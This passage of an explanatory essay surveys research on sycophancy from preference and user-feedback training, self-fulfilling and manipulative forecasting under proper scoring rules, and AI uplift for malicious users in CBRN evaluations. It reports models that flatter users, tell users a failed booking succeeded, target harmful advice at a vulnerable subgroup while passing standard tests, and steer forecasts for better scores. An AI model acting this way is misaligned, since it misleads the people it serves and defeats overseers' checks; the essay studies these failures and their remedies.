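Those models are now several generations old. The newest measurements come from a Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). Agreeing with a correct statement is not sycophantic, so the researchers counted only agreement with claims that called for correction or at least some resistance. A language model graded the answers, and it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of 299 test cases.

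They first examined three large sets of human comparisons. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable reply in a larger share of pairs than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collects judgments from people in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

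This weakens the simple explanation that people love flattery and models learn it from them. But the individual datasets differed widely from one another, which the average does not show. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, whereas the Community Alignment raters slightly disfavoured it. The results seem to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they think they are being asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these datasets, so they could not tell how much sycophancy each would produce.

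Some developers replace human raters with an AI judge, which Shapira and colleagues think might avoid human bias, but the judge still needs instructions. The Meta team picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 steps of training, versions of a small Llama model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time if the judge's instructions emphasised one of these values, and 36.9% if they emphasised its opposite. The gap is modest, even though the team chose values likely to produce one, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. Still, the result shows that the wording of a judge's instructions can lead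 a model to favour agreement even without human raters.

Giving the model a description of the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented people, each designed to tempt a model into agreement, and sent them to 14 models from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus. They then repeated the test with a one-paragraph profile of the person before each message, much as a chatbot with memory might do. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7.0 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

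Even without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it. The users were synthetic and the messages were meant to be difficult, so these figures do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

### Training on the user's own approval

Companies can train a model on the judgments of paid raters, who usually rate other people's conversations, but they can also train it directly on their customers' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated the risk of training on customers' reactions in simulation, before it appeared in a well-known chatbot. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models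 play the users and give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on that feedback.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In another setting, it tried to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and could not see it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Using the software made the model partly an agent, but it deceived users through what it wrote to them.

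Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating the rest properly. This also happened when the descriptions did not call them gullible. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find about two with such a user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change from the original model.

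The researchers designed the feedback so that some users would reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. It also does not show that the model intended to manipulate anyone. When the researchers let the model reason in private, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They interpret this as a rationalisation that training had rewarded.

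On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and that it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. This was the company's own early assessment, and because several things changed at once, it does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

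The checks before the launch had a related weakness. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI report on the episode. But OpenAI decided to release it because users responded well to it in A/B tests, which assign each user one of two versions. The company had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to judge the training, so a model that had learned to please people would be expected to pass.

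OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer more personalisation. The first change should penalise answers that users regret a week later, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of the user's reaction, and a flattered user may never regret the answer. Personalisation could make the problem worse if it works like the profiles in the Meta study.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep using such feedback. Williams and colleagues note that clicks are free, whereas paid raters are expensive, and that satisfied users spend more time with a product. They compare this with recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites and which companies already train on similar signals. Armstrong had imagined a program favouring plans that bring the user back. A company that measures success by return visits can create the same preference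 in a model that does no planning.

OpenAI withdrew the model quickly, which suggests that it did not want a sycophantic one. But the A/B tests show how an ordinary business measure can outweigh a tester's unease.

### Effects on users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic AI made people less inclined to act for the benefit of others and more dependent on the AI. The first finding concerns intentions, so it does not show that flattery changed what people did. The finding about dependence bears on the commercial incentive, because a company that rewards repeat use may reward sycophancy without measuring it.

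The evidence about vulnerable users is much weaker. The claims about Sam Nelson come from his parents' lawsuit, and a court would have to establish both what the chatbot told him and whether it contributed to his death. OpenAI has acknowledged that behaviour like that of the April 2025 update raises concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct, but this does not establish that the update injured anyone.

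The simulation in which 2% of users were gameable is another reason to take individual cases seriously. If training can teach a model to treat a small group differently, good average results do not show that the group is safe. But the simulation's vulnerable users were language models following a prompt, and no one was hurt. Williams and colleagues considered a version with real people too costly and ethically difficult, so direct evidence is likely to remain scarce.

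### What has reduced sycophancy

The most direct remedy is to improve how answers are scored. Sharma and colleagues inserted a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. With this request, the reward model consistently chose less sycophantic replies than it did otherwise.

In another test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 replies about each misconception, and a judge picked the best. When Claude 2's reward model was the judge, about 75% of the replies it picked on the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. A perfect judge, which always preferred the truth, still picked sycophantic replies about 25% of the time, because for some misconceptions the model had written no truthful reply.

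Another approach subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was. In the earlier example with raters who prefer agreement 60% of the time, a penalty of about 0.41 would hold the model at its original 20%. The researchers proved that this penalty changes the trained model as little as possible, but they have not trained a model with it. They cite earlier work in which a cruder penalty reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several replies.

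The penalty requires a detector for replies that endorse a false belief. Agreement is hard to detect when a user only hints at a view, or when a reply supports the view by leaving out the other side. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced bad behaviour, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and began to talk users out of the trip, which the filter was less likely to catch. Adding ordinary safety examples worked poorly in the therapy task, even when they made up 75% of the training data. These examples did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

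Developers can also change the information a model has about the person asking. In the Meta study, inserting 32,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated science and coding conversation between the profile and the question cut the profile's effect from 7.0 points to 3.9. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of withholding or rewriting the profile when a question calls for factual correction.

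The differences between models in that study were larger than the effect of any of these remedies. Without a profile, the least sycophantic model agreed inappropriately with 0.18% of the messages and the most sycophantic with 47.88%. Some of Anthropic's Claude models were close to zero. Developers can evidently train a model to resist this kind of pressure in a single reply. Resisting it over months of conversation with someone who rewards agreement is a harder test, and the simulated therapy model shows that a good score on a standard sycophancy test does not guarantee that a model will pass it.

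## Predictions that change what they predict

Looking up the facts can expose a flattering falsehood, but it may not expose a mistaken forecast, because people who read the forecast can change the facts before anyone checks. Suppose a newspaper's AI system announces that a bank will probably suffer a run. Depositors read this and withdraw their money, the bank runs out of cash, and the forecast is recorded as correct, even though the bank might have survived without the forecast.

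Researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. It covers any prediction that changes the probability of the thing predicted. The bank example comes from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), who asked in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* whether a forecaster that tries to maximise its score will still report what it believes. They write p for the probability that the forecaster reports and f(p) for the event's true probability once people have read the report. If nobody reacts, f(p) is the same number whatever p is. A report is a fixed point if

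p = f(p)

which means that it is accurate given that people have seen it.

Forecasting seems well suited to a tool or an oracle when the forecasts don't affect the events they predict. Developers can score the forecasts against those events instead of readers' opinions, which avoids the problem with ratings. If an event depends on the forecast, this scoring brings back a version of the same problem.

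### Why scoring normally rewards honesty

A common way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score, the squared error of the forecast. If the event happens, the error is (1 − p)², and if it does not, the error is p². Lower is better. When the event's true probability is q, the average error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² measures how far the report p is from the true probability q. The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the event is, and even a perfect forecaster cannot avoid it. If the report has no effect on q, the forecaster can reduce only (p − q)², so it does best by reporting q.

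A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they actually believe. One example is the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. The guarantee of honesty depends on the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

Without that assumption, the forecaster can also reduce q(1 − q). This term is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance of happening, and it shrinks to zero as the event becomes certain or impossible. The forecaster can therefore improve its score by making the world more predictable.

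### A forecaster that gains by being wrong

Suppose that the event responds to the forecast according to

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The event has a 20% chance if the forecaster calls it impossible and an 80% chance if the forecaster calls it certain. To find the fixed point, set p = 0.2 + 0.6p, which gives 0.4p = 0.2 and so p = 0.5. No other report is accurate. The errors for five possible reports are:

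| Report p | True probability f(p) | Error from inaccuracy | Unavoidable error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.2275 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

For any p, the total is 0.20 + 0.20p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, so the only accurate forecast gets the worst score. Reporting 0 or 1 adds 0.04 for inaccuracy but subtracts 0.09 because the event becomes easier to predict.

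A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore announce a probability of 0% or 100%, even when its own calculations show that the announcement is false, and the announcement will move the event's probability by 30 percentage points. Both extremes earn the same expected score. If the event is a bank run, the score gives the forecaster no incentive to choose the announcement that makes the bank likely to survive over the one that makes it likely to fail.

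This forecaster's announcements come true four times out of five, which would impress someone who only counted hits. An auditor could still catch the forecaster by checking many such forecasts and finding that its "certain" events happen only 80% of the time.

### How general the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that choosing a different proper scoring rule does not remove the problem. For every strictly proper rule, meaning one under which only the honest report is normally best, there are worlds with a single fixed point where another report scores higher. This can happen even when a change in the report has a smaller effect on the event, as in the worked example, where moving the report by ten points changes the event's probability by only six. They also showed that if f is smooth and drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, a best report strictly between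 0 and 1 is almost never a fixed point.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the world responds to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the report with the best expected score is off by at most the steepest slope of f times the report's distance from 50%, where f gives the event's probability as a function of the report. Even if the slope is only 0.2, the forecaster may improve its expected score by being wrong by up to ten percentage points.

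For yes-or-no questions, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can build a rule that makes the error as small as they like, but the stakes become extremely uneven. Oesterheld and colleagues compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They proved that every rule that guarantees a small enough error has this problem. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

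These theorems concern a forecaster that knows exactly how people will respond, which the person asking does not, and reports whatever maximises its expected score. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated linear responses, the researchers found substantial errors in many of the 948 cases they completed. The simulations show what an ideal score-maximiser would do in an artificial world, but not how strongly real events respond to forecasts or whether present AI systems reason in this way.

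One possible remedy is to punish a forecaster for misreporting. Chan (2022) examined this in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, using two simple models of how people respond to forecasts. Under "drift", the probability moves towards the forecast, as when a prediction of inflation makes people buy early and pushes up prices. Under "reversion", a confident forecast moves the probability back towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Chan added an audit that is more likely to catch the forecaster the further its report is from the original probability.

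Chan proved that under both models and any strictly proper scoring rule, no audit penalty makes the original probability the best report unless that probability is exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. For example, suppose the original probability is 60%, drift is as strong as in the worked example, and the expected penalty equals the squared distance between the report and 60%. The best report under the Brier score is then 67.5%. Making the penalty five times as large lowers the best report to 61.25%, which is close to the honest report but still above it.

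Chan also found a rule that does work, which pays the forecaster the same amount whatever happens. The report then affects the forecaster's payoff only through the audit, so the forecaster does best by being honest. This resembles paying a human expert a salary and punishing misconduct. Chan was unsure how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty during training, but the audit requires some knowledge of the right answer, and a user with that knowledge would have less need of the forecast.

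It is also unclear which probability an honest forecaster should report. Chan treats the original probability as the truth, but under reversion that figure can be badly wrong once people read it. If a candidate starts with a 90% chance of winning, reporting that figure lowers the chance to about 64% under Chan's formula. The fixed point, where the forecast stays accurate after people read it, is about 78%. A voter who wants to know what will happen needs this figure, but the original 90% is more useful to a historian studying how strong the candidate was before the forecast.

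### Several accurate forecasts, or none

Even a forecaster that reports only fixed points may have a choice among them. Oesterheld and colleagues gave their bank this response:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so any of these three forecasts of a run would be accurate if the newspaper published it. The public would much prefer 10%, but 10% and 90% have the same Brier score, an average squared error of 0.09.

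A forecaster free to report anything would be worse for the bank. Under the formula, its error is lowest, at 0.054, when it announces that a run is certain, and that announcement makes a run about 95% likely. It could instead have made an accurate forecast that left the bank fairly safe.

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) illustrates this kind of choice. A company builds a machine to answer questions about the future as accurately as possible. If it predicts that stocks will rise, people buy and stocks rise, and if it predicts that they will fall, people sell and they fall. Either prediction would come true, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the machine makes. The machine ends up choosing the direction of the market, though nobody asked it to, and its choice may depend on an accident of how it works or on which future is easier to predict.

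*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* argues that a machine can make self-fulfilling predictions without knowing that it influences the world. It might have learned only that some source's predictions always seem to come true. If it guesses what that source will say, works out what would follow, and revises the guess until it matches the outcome, it can arrive at a self-fulfilling forecast without recognising the source as itself.

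In other cases, no accurate forecast exists. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever a forecast gives a wave of Covid-19 more than a 50% chance. Distancing always prevents the wave, which otherwise always comes. Any forecast above 50% therefore makes the true chance zero, and any forecast of 50% or less makes it 100%.

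This result depends on the officials' sudden change of policy at 50%. If the true probability changes continuously with the forecast, at least one fixed point must exist, because the graph of f must meet the line y = p somewhere between 0 and 1. But the outcome at a fixed point may still be bad, and a self-defeating forecast may be the most useful one the officials receive.

### Which training methods reward influence

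A system can reach a fixed point without choosing its answers for their effect on the world. Whether it chooses them that way depends on what training changes and what it holds constant. Treutlein and Hudson explain this in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, and the formal results also appear in the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues.

Suppose the system in the worked example starts by reporting 90%. The true probability is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 74%. Developers collect outcomes and train the system to match them, treating those outcomes as given. The system next reports 74%, which makes the true probability 64.4%. Another round lowers the true probability to about 58.6%, and with further rounds the reports approach the fixed point of 50%. The training never compares what would have happened under different reports.

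Now suppose the developers try many reports, observe the score each one earns after people have reacted, and make the high-scoring reports more common. Starting from 90%, a slightly higher report earns a slightly better score, so training pushes the system towards 100%. With the same world and the same scoring formula, the system now reports a false certainty instead of an accurate forecast.

Ordinary supervised training on observed outcomes works like the approach that ends at 50%. It adjusts the forecast while treating each outcome as fixed, which researchers call a "stop-gradient". Small adjustments after each outcome work the same way as full retraining, although reaching a fixed point requires suitable conditions. In the bank example, full retraining leads to 10% from a forecast just below 60% and to 90% from one just above it, so whether the bank survives could depend on where the forecast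 happened to start.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning behaves like the approach that ends at 100% if the reward is the score of a forecast that people have already read. Q-learning, which learns to estimate the score each answer will earn, has the same effect. So does a search over training settings that keeps whichever system gets the best total score in deployment. Even if each system in that search learns by a method that ignores its own influence, selecting the system with the best score still rewards influence.

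Training on historical data gives no advantage to a system that influences events, because nothing it outputs can change the past. This is reassuring about much of the training of language models, but the guarantee concerns the training data only. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists several ways in which score-seeking influence could still arise:

- The model may have learned to search through possible answers for the one with the best expected score, and may go on doing so when its answers affect events.
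- A model trained only on the past may generalise in an unintended way once it is deployed where it can influence outcomes.
- Economic competition, or some other process that selects among whole models, may favour those that make events easier to predict.
- Future developers may build powerful models by methods that do not rely on gradual adjustment at all.

Hudson presents these as possibilities. Which one deserves the most concern depends on how developers train and select forecasting systems, and it can differ between two systems that look identical to the user.

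### Evidence from hospitals and markets

Predictions made in hospitals can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care. The patient then dies, and the prediction looks correct in the records. Other models estimate a patient's chance of returning to hospital soon after going home. A high estimate can prompt extra care that prevents the return, so the prediction looks wrong.

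A hospital that judged these models only by their accuracy might keep the one that contributed to a death and discard the one that helped a patient recover. Retraining could make the error harder to see, because if the new training data counts deaths after the withdrawal of treatment as ordinary deaths, the next model learns that similar patients rarely survive.

These cases establish a plausible mechanism, but not how many deaths it causes. Doctors often withdraw treatment from patients who would have died anyway, and nobody can observe whether a particular patient would have survived if treatment had continued. Measuring the effect would require a comparison, such as showing doctors the model's estimate for some randomly chosen patients and withholding it for others. High accuracy on old records cannot replace that comparison, because self-fulfilling predictions also count as accurate.

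Prediction markets give better data on forecasts than on the forecasts' effects. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a public estimate of the event's probability. Nechepurenko (2026), a researcher at the company Devnull, argues in *Price as Focal Point* that such prices can coordinate the behaviour of donors, journalists, officials and voters. Each may privately suspect that a candidate is failing, and can see from a public price that others suspect it too.

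Nechepurenko uses trading data to measure price movements after three shocks during the 2024 US presidential campaign. After the June debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory rose by 11.1 percentage points, but only 2.0 points of the gain remained four hours later. After the July assassination attempt on Trump, the price rose by 10.9 points and stayed there. When Biden left the race, it fell by 3.9 points and then recovered about half of the loss.

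The claim that the prices then changed the campaign comes from a model. Nechepurenko writes the outcome as a function of political conditions, chance and the market price, and acknowledges that testing the claim requires estimating how much a change in price changes the outcome. The paper does not estimate this for the three shocks. It proposes an index of how much social force a price movement should have, based on whether the movement lasts, whether traders agree, and whether trading is widely spread. The index is about 0.68 for the assassination attempt and about 0.15 for the debate. These figures depend on assumptions because the trading data did not directly report how concentrated the traders' positions were.

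The debate shows why the effect is hard to isolate. The market's estimate of the chance that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% beforehand to roughly 50% the next day, and he withdrew the following month. But donors and party officials had watched the same debate as the traders, so the price may have influenced them or only reflected a judgment they were already reaching. Nechepurenko describes the evidence on how public forecasts affect behaviour as mixed, and expects stronger effects on political elites than on ordinary voters.

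None of these measurements involved forecasts written by language models. A chatbot's private reply may coordinate people less than a public market price, though a newspaper can publish either. The mathematics shows that a score-maximising forecaster can raise its score by exploiting any influence its forecasts have on outcomes, and the hospital and market cases make it credible that forecasts sometimes have such influence. A measured case of an AI forecaster learning to exploit this influence outside an artificial environment would be much stronger evidence.

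### Forecasts for each possible action

One way to avoid the problem is to ask about something the forecast cannot affect. Counterfactual oracles, for example, would forecast what happens if nobody reads the answer. A conditional forecast instead gives a separate probability of the outcome for each action people might take in response.

In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a Covid-19 forecaster reports that a wave is certain without social distancing and impossible with it. Officials read both predictions and choose distancing. The forecast has changed their decision, but both predictions remain true because each describes what would happen under a particular policy.

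The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the listed actions. If frightened people also avoid crowds on their own initiative, "distancing" and "no distancing" do not describe everything the forecast changes. Boeken and colleagues proved that when we know only which factors influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast affects the outcome through the listed actions alone.

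A forecaster may not report a correct forecast even when one exists. In an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on decision markets, one option succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%. Suppose the first is a new drug, the second is an old one, and a doctor prescribes whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses the new drug, and the average Brier error is 0.25. If the forecaster reports the old drug's rate accurately but says the new drug works only 20% of the time, the doctor chooses the old drug, and the average error falls to about 0.19.

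The forecaster is not penalized for its false claim about the new drug, because no patient takes the drug and the claim is never tested. Every forecast that was tested will again have been correct. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot generally prevent this kind of manipulation, even when correct conditional forecasts exist.

They propose two fixes. One rewards the forecaster for how much the user actually benefits, with a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in expected benefit between any two options, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the user to a worse one. This aligns the forecaster's incentives with the user's interests, but somebody has to express those interests as a number. Yudkowsky's program for choosing explanations had the same problem, because it needed a measure of a good outcome.

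The other repair removes the reward for predictability. In the worked example, the forecaster gained by lowering the unavoidable error, q(1 − q). If the scorer subtracts that term, only the inaccuracy (p − q)² remains. Reporting 0 or 1 then costs 0.04, while reporting 50% costs nothing. The scorer does not know q, but can estimate the inaccuracy from n outcomes that followed the same forecast. If the event happened in a share m of them, an estimate that is right on average is

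(m − p)² − m(1 − m)/(n − 1)

The formula requires at least two outcomes. That is practical for a forecast about many similar patients, but a presidential election happens once.

Subtracting predictability also falls short in the drug example. The forecaster neither gains nor loses by lying about the new drug, since honest and dishonest forecasts both get a perfect score for the drug that patients take. To give it a reason to tell the truth, the doctor would have to prescribe each drug to some patients. That may be acceptable when both drugs are reasonable choices, but nobody should try a disastrous option just to give a forecaster a reason to be honest.

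### Forecasters in competition

Hudson's repair uses two or more forecasters and rewards each for being more accurate than the others. With two forecasters, each receives

own score − rival's score

so one's gain is always the other's loss. Steering the user towards an easy question no longer helps, because it makes the question equally easy for the rival.

In the two-drug example, suppose the doctor believes the more favourable forecast for each drug. If both forecasters claim that the new drug works 20% of the time, the doctor prescribes the old drug and the forecasters tie. But if either one reports the true figure of 50%, the doctor prescribes the new drug, and that forecaster's average error is 0.09 lower than the other's. Forecasters that each seek a higher score therefore won't keep agreeing on the false figure. Exaggerating how well the old drug works also fails, because patients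 then take it and the forecaster that exaggerated loses to an honest rival.

Hudson proved that under this arrangement, the user chooses the best option and every forecaster reports honestly about it. No scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee this without making the competition zero-sum. This suggests that developers would have to build the incentive deliberately, since ordinary accuracy training is unlikely to produce it.

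The proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Two copies of one model have nearly the same information, but they also share the same mistakes. If both sincerely but wrongly estimate that the new drug works 20% of the time, neither has any reason to correct the other, even though competition can expose a lie that a rival recognises.

A forecaster also has less incentive to be honest about rejected options than about the chosen one, because it usually neither gains nor loses from a moderate error about an action nobody takes. Hudson shows that the user can strengthen this incentive by choosing randomly among acceptable options, without ever choosing clearly terrible ones.

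Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the networks improve their scores by influencing which action a simulated user chose. Networks trained without competition became very accurate about the chosen action, partly by steering the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions improved at first but then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped rising. Networks trained in zero-sum competition kept improving on both measures.

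In another experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the simulated user. Zero-sum training between two slightly different predictions from the same network reduced the manipulation faster and further than training that blocked the reward for influence. Hudson suspects this happened because the user tried a wider range of actions during training. The user had fixed preferences and a short list of choices, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that it would work on forecasts about an economy or an election.

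A short list of actions can also bring back the original problem. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for a forecast of how much they will enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what they would order. If the forecast is that they will not enjoy a certain restaurant, they may order a cheap dish there and not enjoy it. The professor could ask about each dish instead, and Hudson shows how to search a very long list of actions with few comparisons. But someone still has to describe the actions in enough detail that the forecast cannot change anything important left out of the description.

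## Users who want to do harm

Accurate answers can also cause harm, because some users want them in order to hurt someone. The better a tool works, the more dangerous it is when such users have it. Karnofsky conceded this to Tallinn in 2011, but neither of them tried to estimate how much a tool's answers would add to what a malicious person could already do.

### A person can supply the agency

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about catastrophic risk concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best people at work that brings power, such as research or persuasion; they make plans and carry them out; and they understand what would follow if they gained power over people. Carlsmith argues that such a system would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

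A tool may be highly capable without setting goals or acting on plans, but its user can do both. For example, an intelligence agency might have a system that is excellent at persuasion and strategic analysis but has no aims of its own. Staff could break a plan for taking control of a country into questions, put them to the system, and decide for themselves when to act and when to hide. If they succeeded, people would lose their freedom just as they would if an AI had devised the plan.

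Every powerful technology is dangerous in the wrong hands, but one model can help in many fields at once, and copying it costs almost nothing, whereas each nuclear weapon needs its own fuel. Even if the staff and the system together form an agent, so that the agency has only moved somewhere else, its location affects how others can stop it. People who plan an attack have to talk to each other, buy things and recruit, and the police can notice. They can also direct only so many projects at a time. However, a developer who succeeds in building a system with no goals has done nothing to prevent this kind of harm.

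A catastrophe does not require the AI itself to be an agent, but a capable AI and a malicious person may not be enough to cause one, since someone with an excellent plan may still be unable to carry it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, finds that AI systems can lower the expertise an attacker needs by gathering scattered information, interpreting it and tailoring it to a malicious project. It also finds substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the overall risk of biological and chemical attacks, because attackers still need equipment and regulated materials and must carry out difficult procedures.

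### What an answer can supply

| Step | What an answer can contribute | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Encouragement, if the model is sycophantic | A wish to do harm |
| Knowledge | Explanations, and help with finding and reading research | Some way to tell good advice from bad |
| Materials | An account of what a project requires | Money, equipment and any regulated substances |
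| Skill | Advice when something goes wrong | Practice |
| Execution | A plan | The ability to carry it out without being caught |

The chance that a given person completes an attack is the product of the chances of getting through each step, given success at the earlier ones:

P = intent × knowledge × materials × skill × execution

If a model raises someone's chance of getting the knowledge from 10% to 40% and the other factors stay the same, P quadruples. But the other factors may change, because people who reach the laboratory only because of a chatbot are probably worse at laboratory work than those who would have got there anyway.

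A trained biologist who already has a 95% chance of getting the knowledge can gain at most about 5% from this step. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, predicts that specialists will gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting more than new basic competence. But a small relative gain for an expert can add more risk than a large one for a novice. Quadrupling a novice's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 adds 3 in 10,000, while raising an expert's chance by 5%, from 500 to 525 in 10,000, adds 25 in 10,000. Novices far outnumber experts, so which group adds more to the total risk depends on how many in each want to do harm, and nobody has good figures for that.

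In an early demonstration of the knowledge step in 2022, researchers altered a drug-design program that normally avoids toxic molecules so that it favoured them. It produced 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026). In terms of Karnofsky's loop, the users changed the parameter P and the program worked as designed, with no goal of its own and no deception.

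The experiment produced a list of designs, but somebody would still have to make the molecules, and computer predictions of what a molecule does can be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that laws and treaties make it hard for researchers to study whether toxins designed by AI work. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily a user can redirect a tool than of how many usable weapons it found.

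### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources they already have. An answer that looks dangerous therefore gives no uplift if a search engine would have helped as much. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word alone does not specify a study's design or the quantity it estimates. To interpret an uplift figure, readers need to know who took part, what resources the comparison group could use, what tasks the participants did and how the researchers scored them.

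In one of the largest studies, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased model on 527 people with limited scientific training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The participants wrote plans for imaginary attacks. Some had only the internet, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Experts then scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and likely success without knowing whether the participant had used the model.

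The researchers counted an improvement as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale, for both new and revised plans. By that standard, the model gave material uplift for radiological attacks, but not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. Amazon, where several of the researchers work, then changed the model's training and content filter, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when retested.

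In biology, the experts rated the model's instruction as equal to a specialist teacher's in 19% of cases, but the plans did not improve enough to meet the standard. Good answers evidently do not guarantee a better plan. The standard is strict, though, because a model that greatly helped people write plans but did little to help revise them would not meet it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the scores for likely success are experts' guesses.

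### "The information was already available"

The comparison group in uplift studies has internet access, so these studies directly test the objection that malicious users could find the same information online without a chatbot.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of hard biology problems to solve on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds worked on six of the sets over two months, and 47 people with technical training worked on the two that required programming. Access to several leading models of mid-2025 raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. It multiplied the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

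The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. One weakness is that the results for most sets come from ten people, who knew whether they were using AI.

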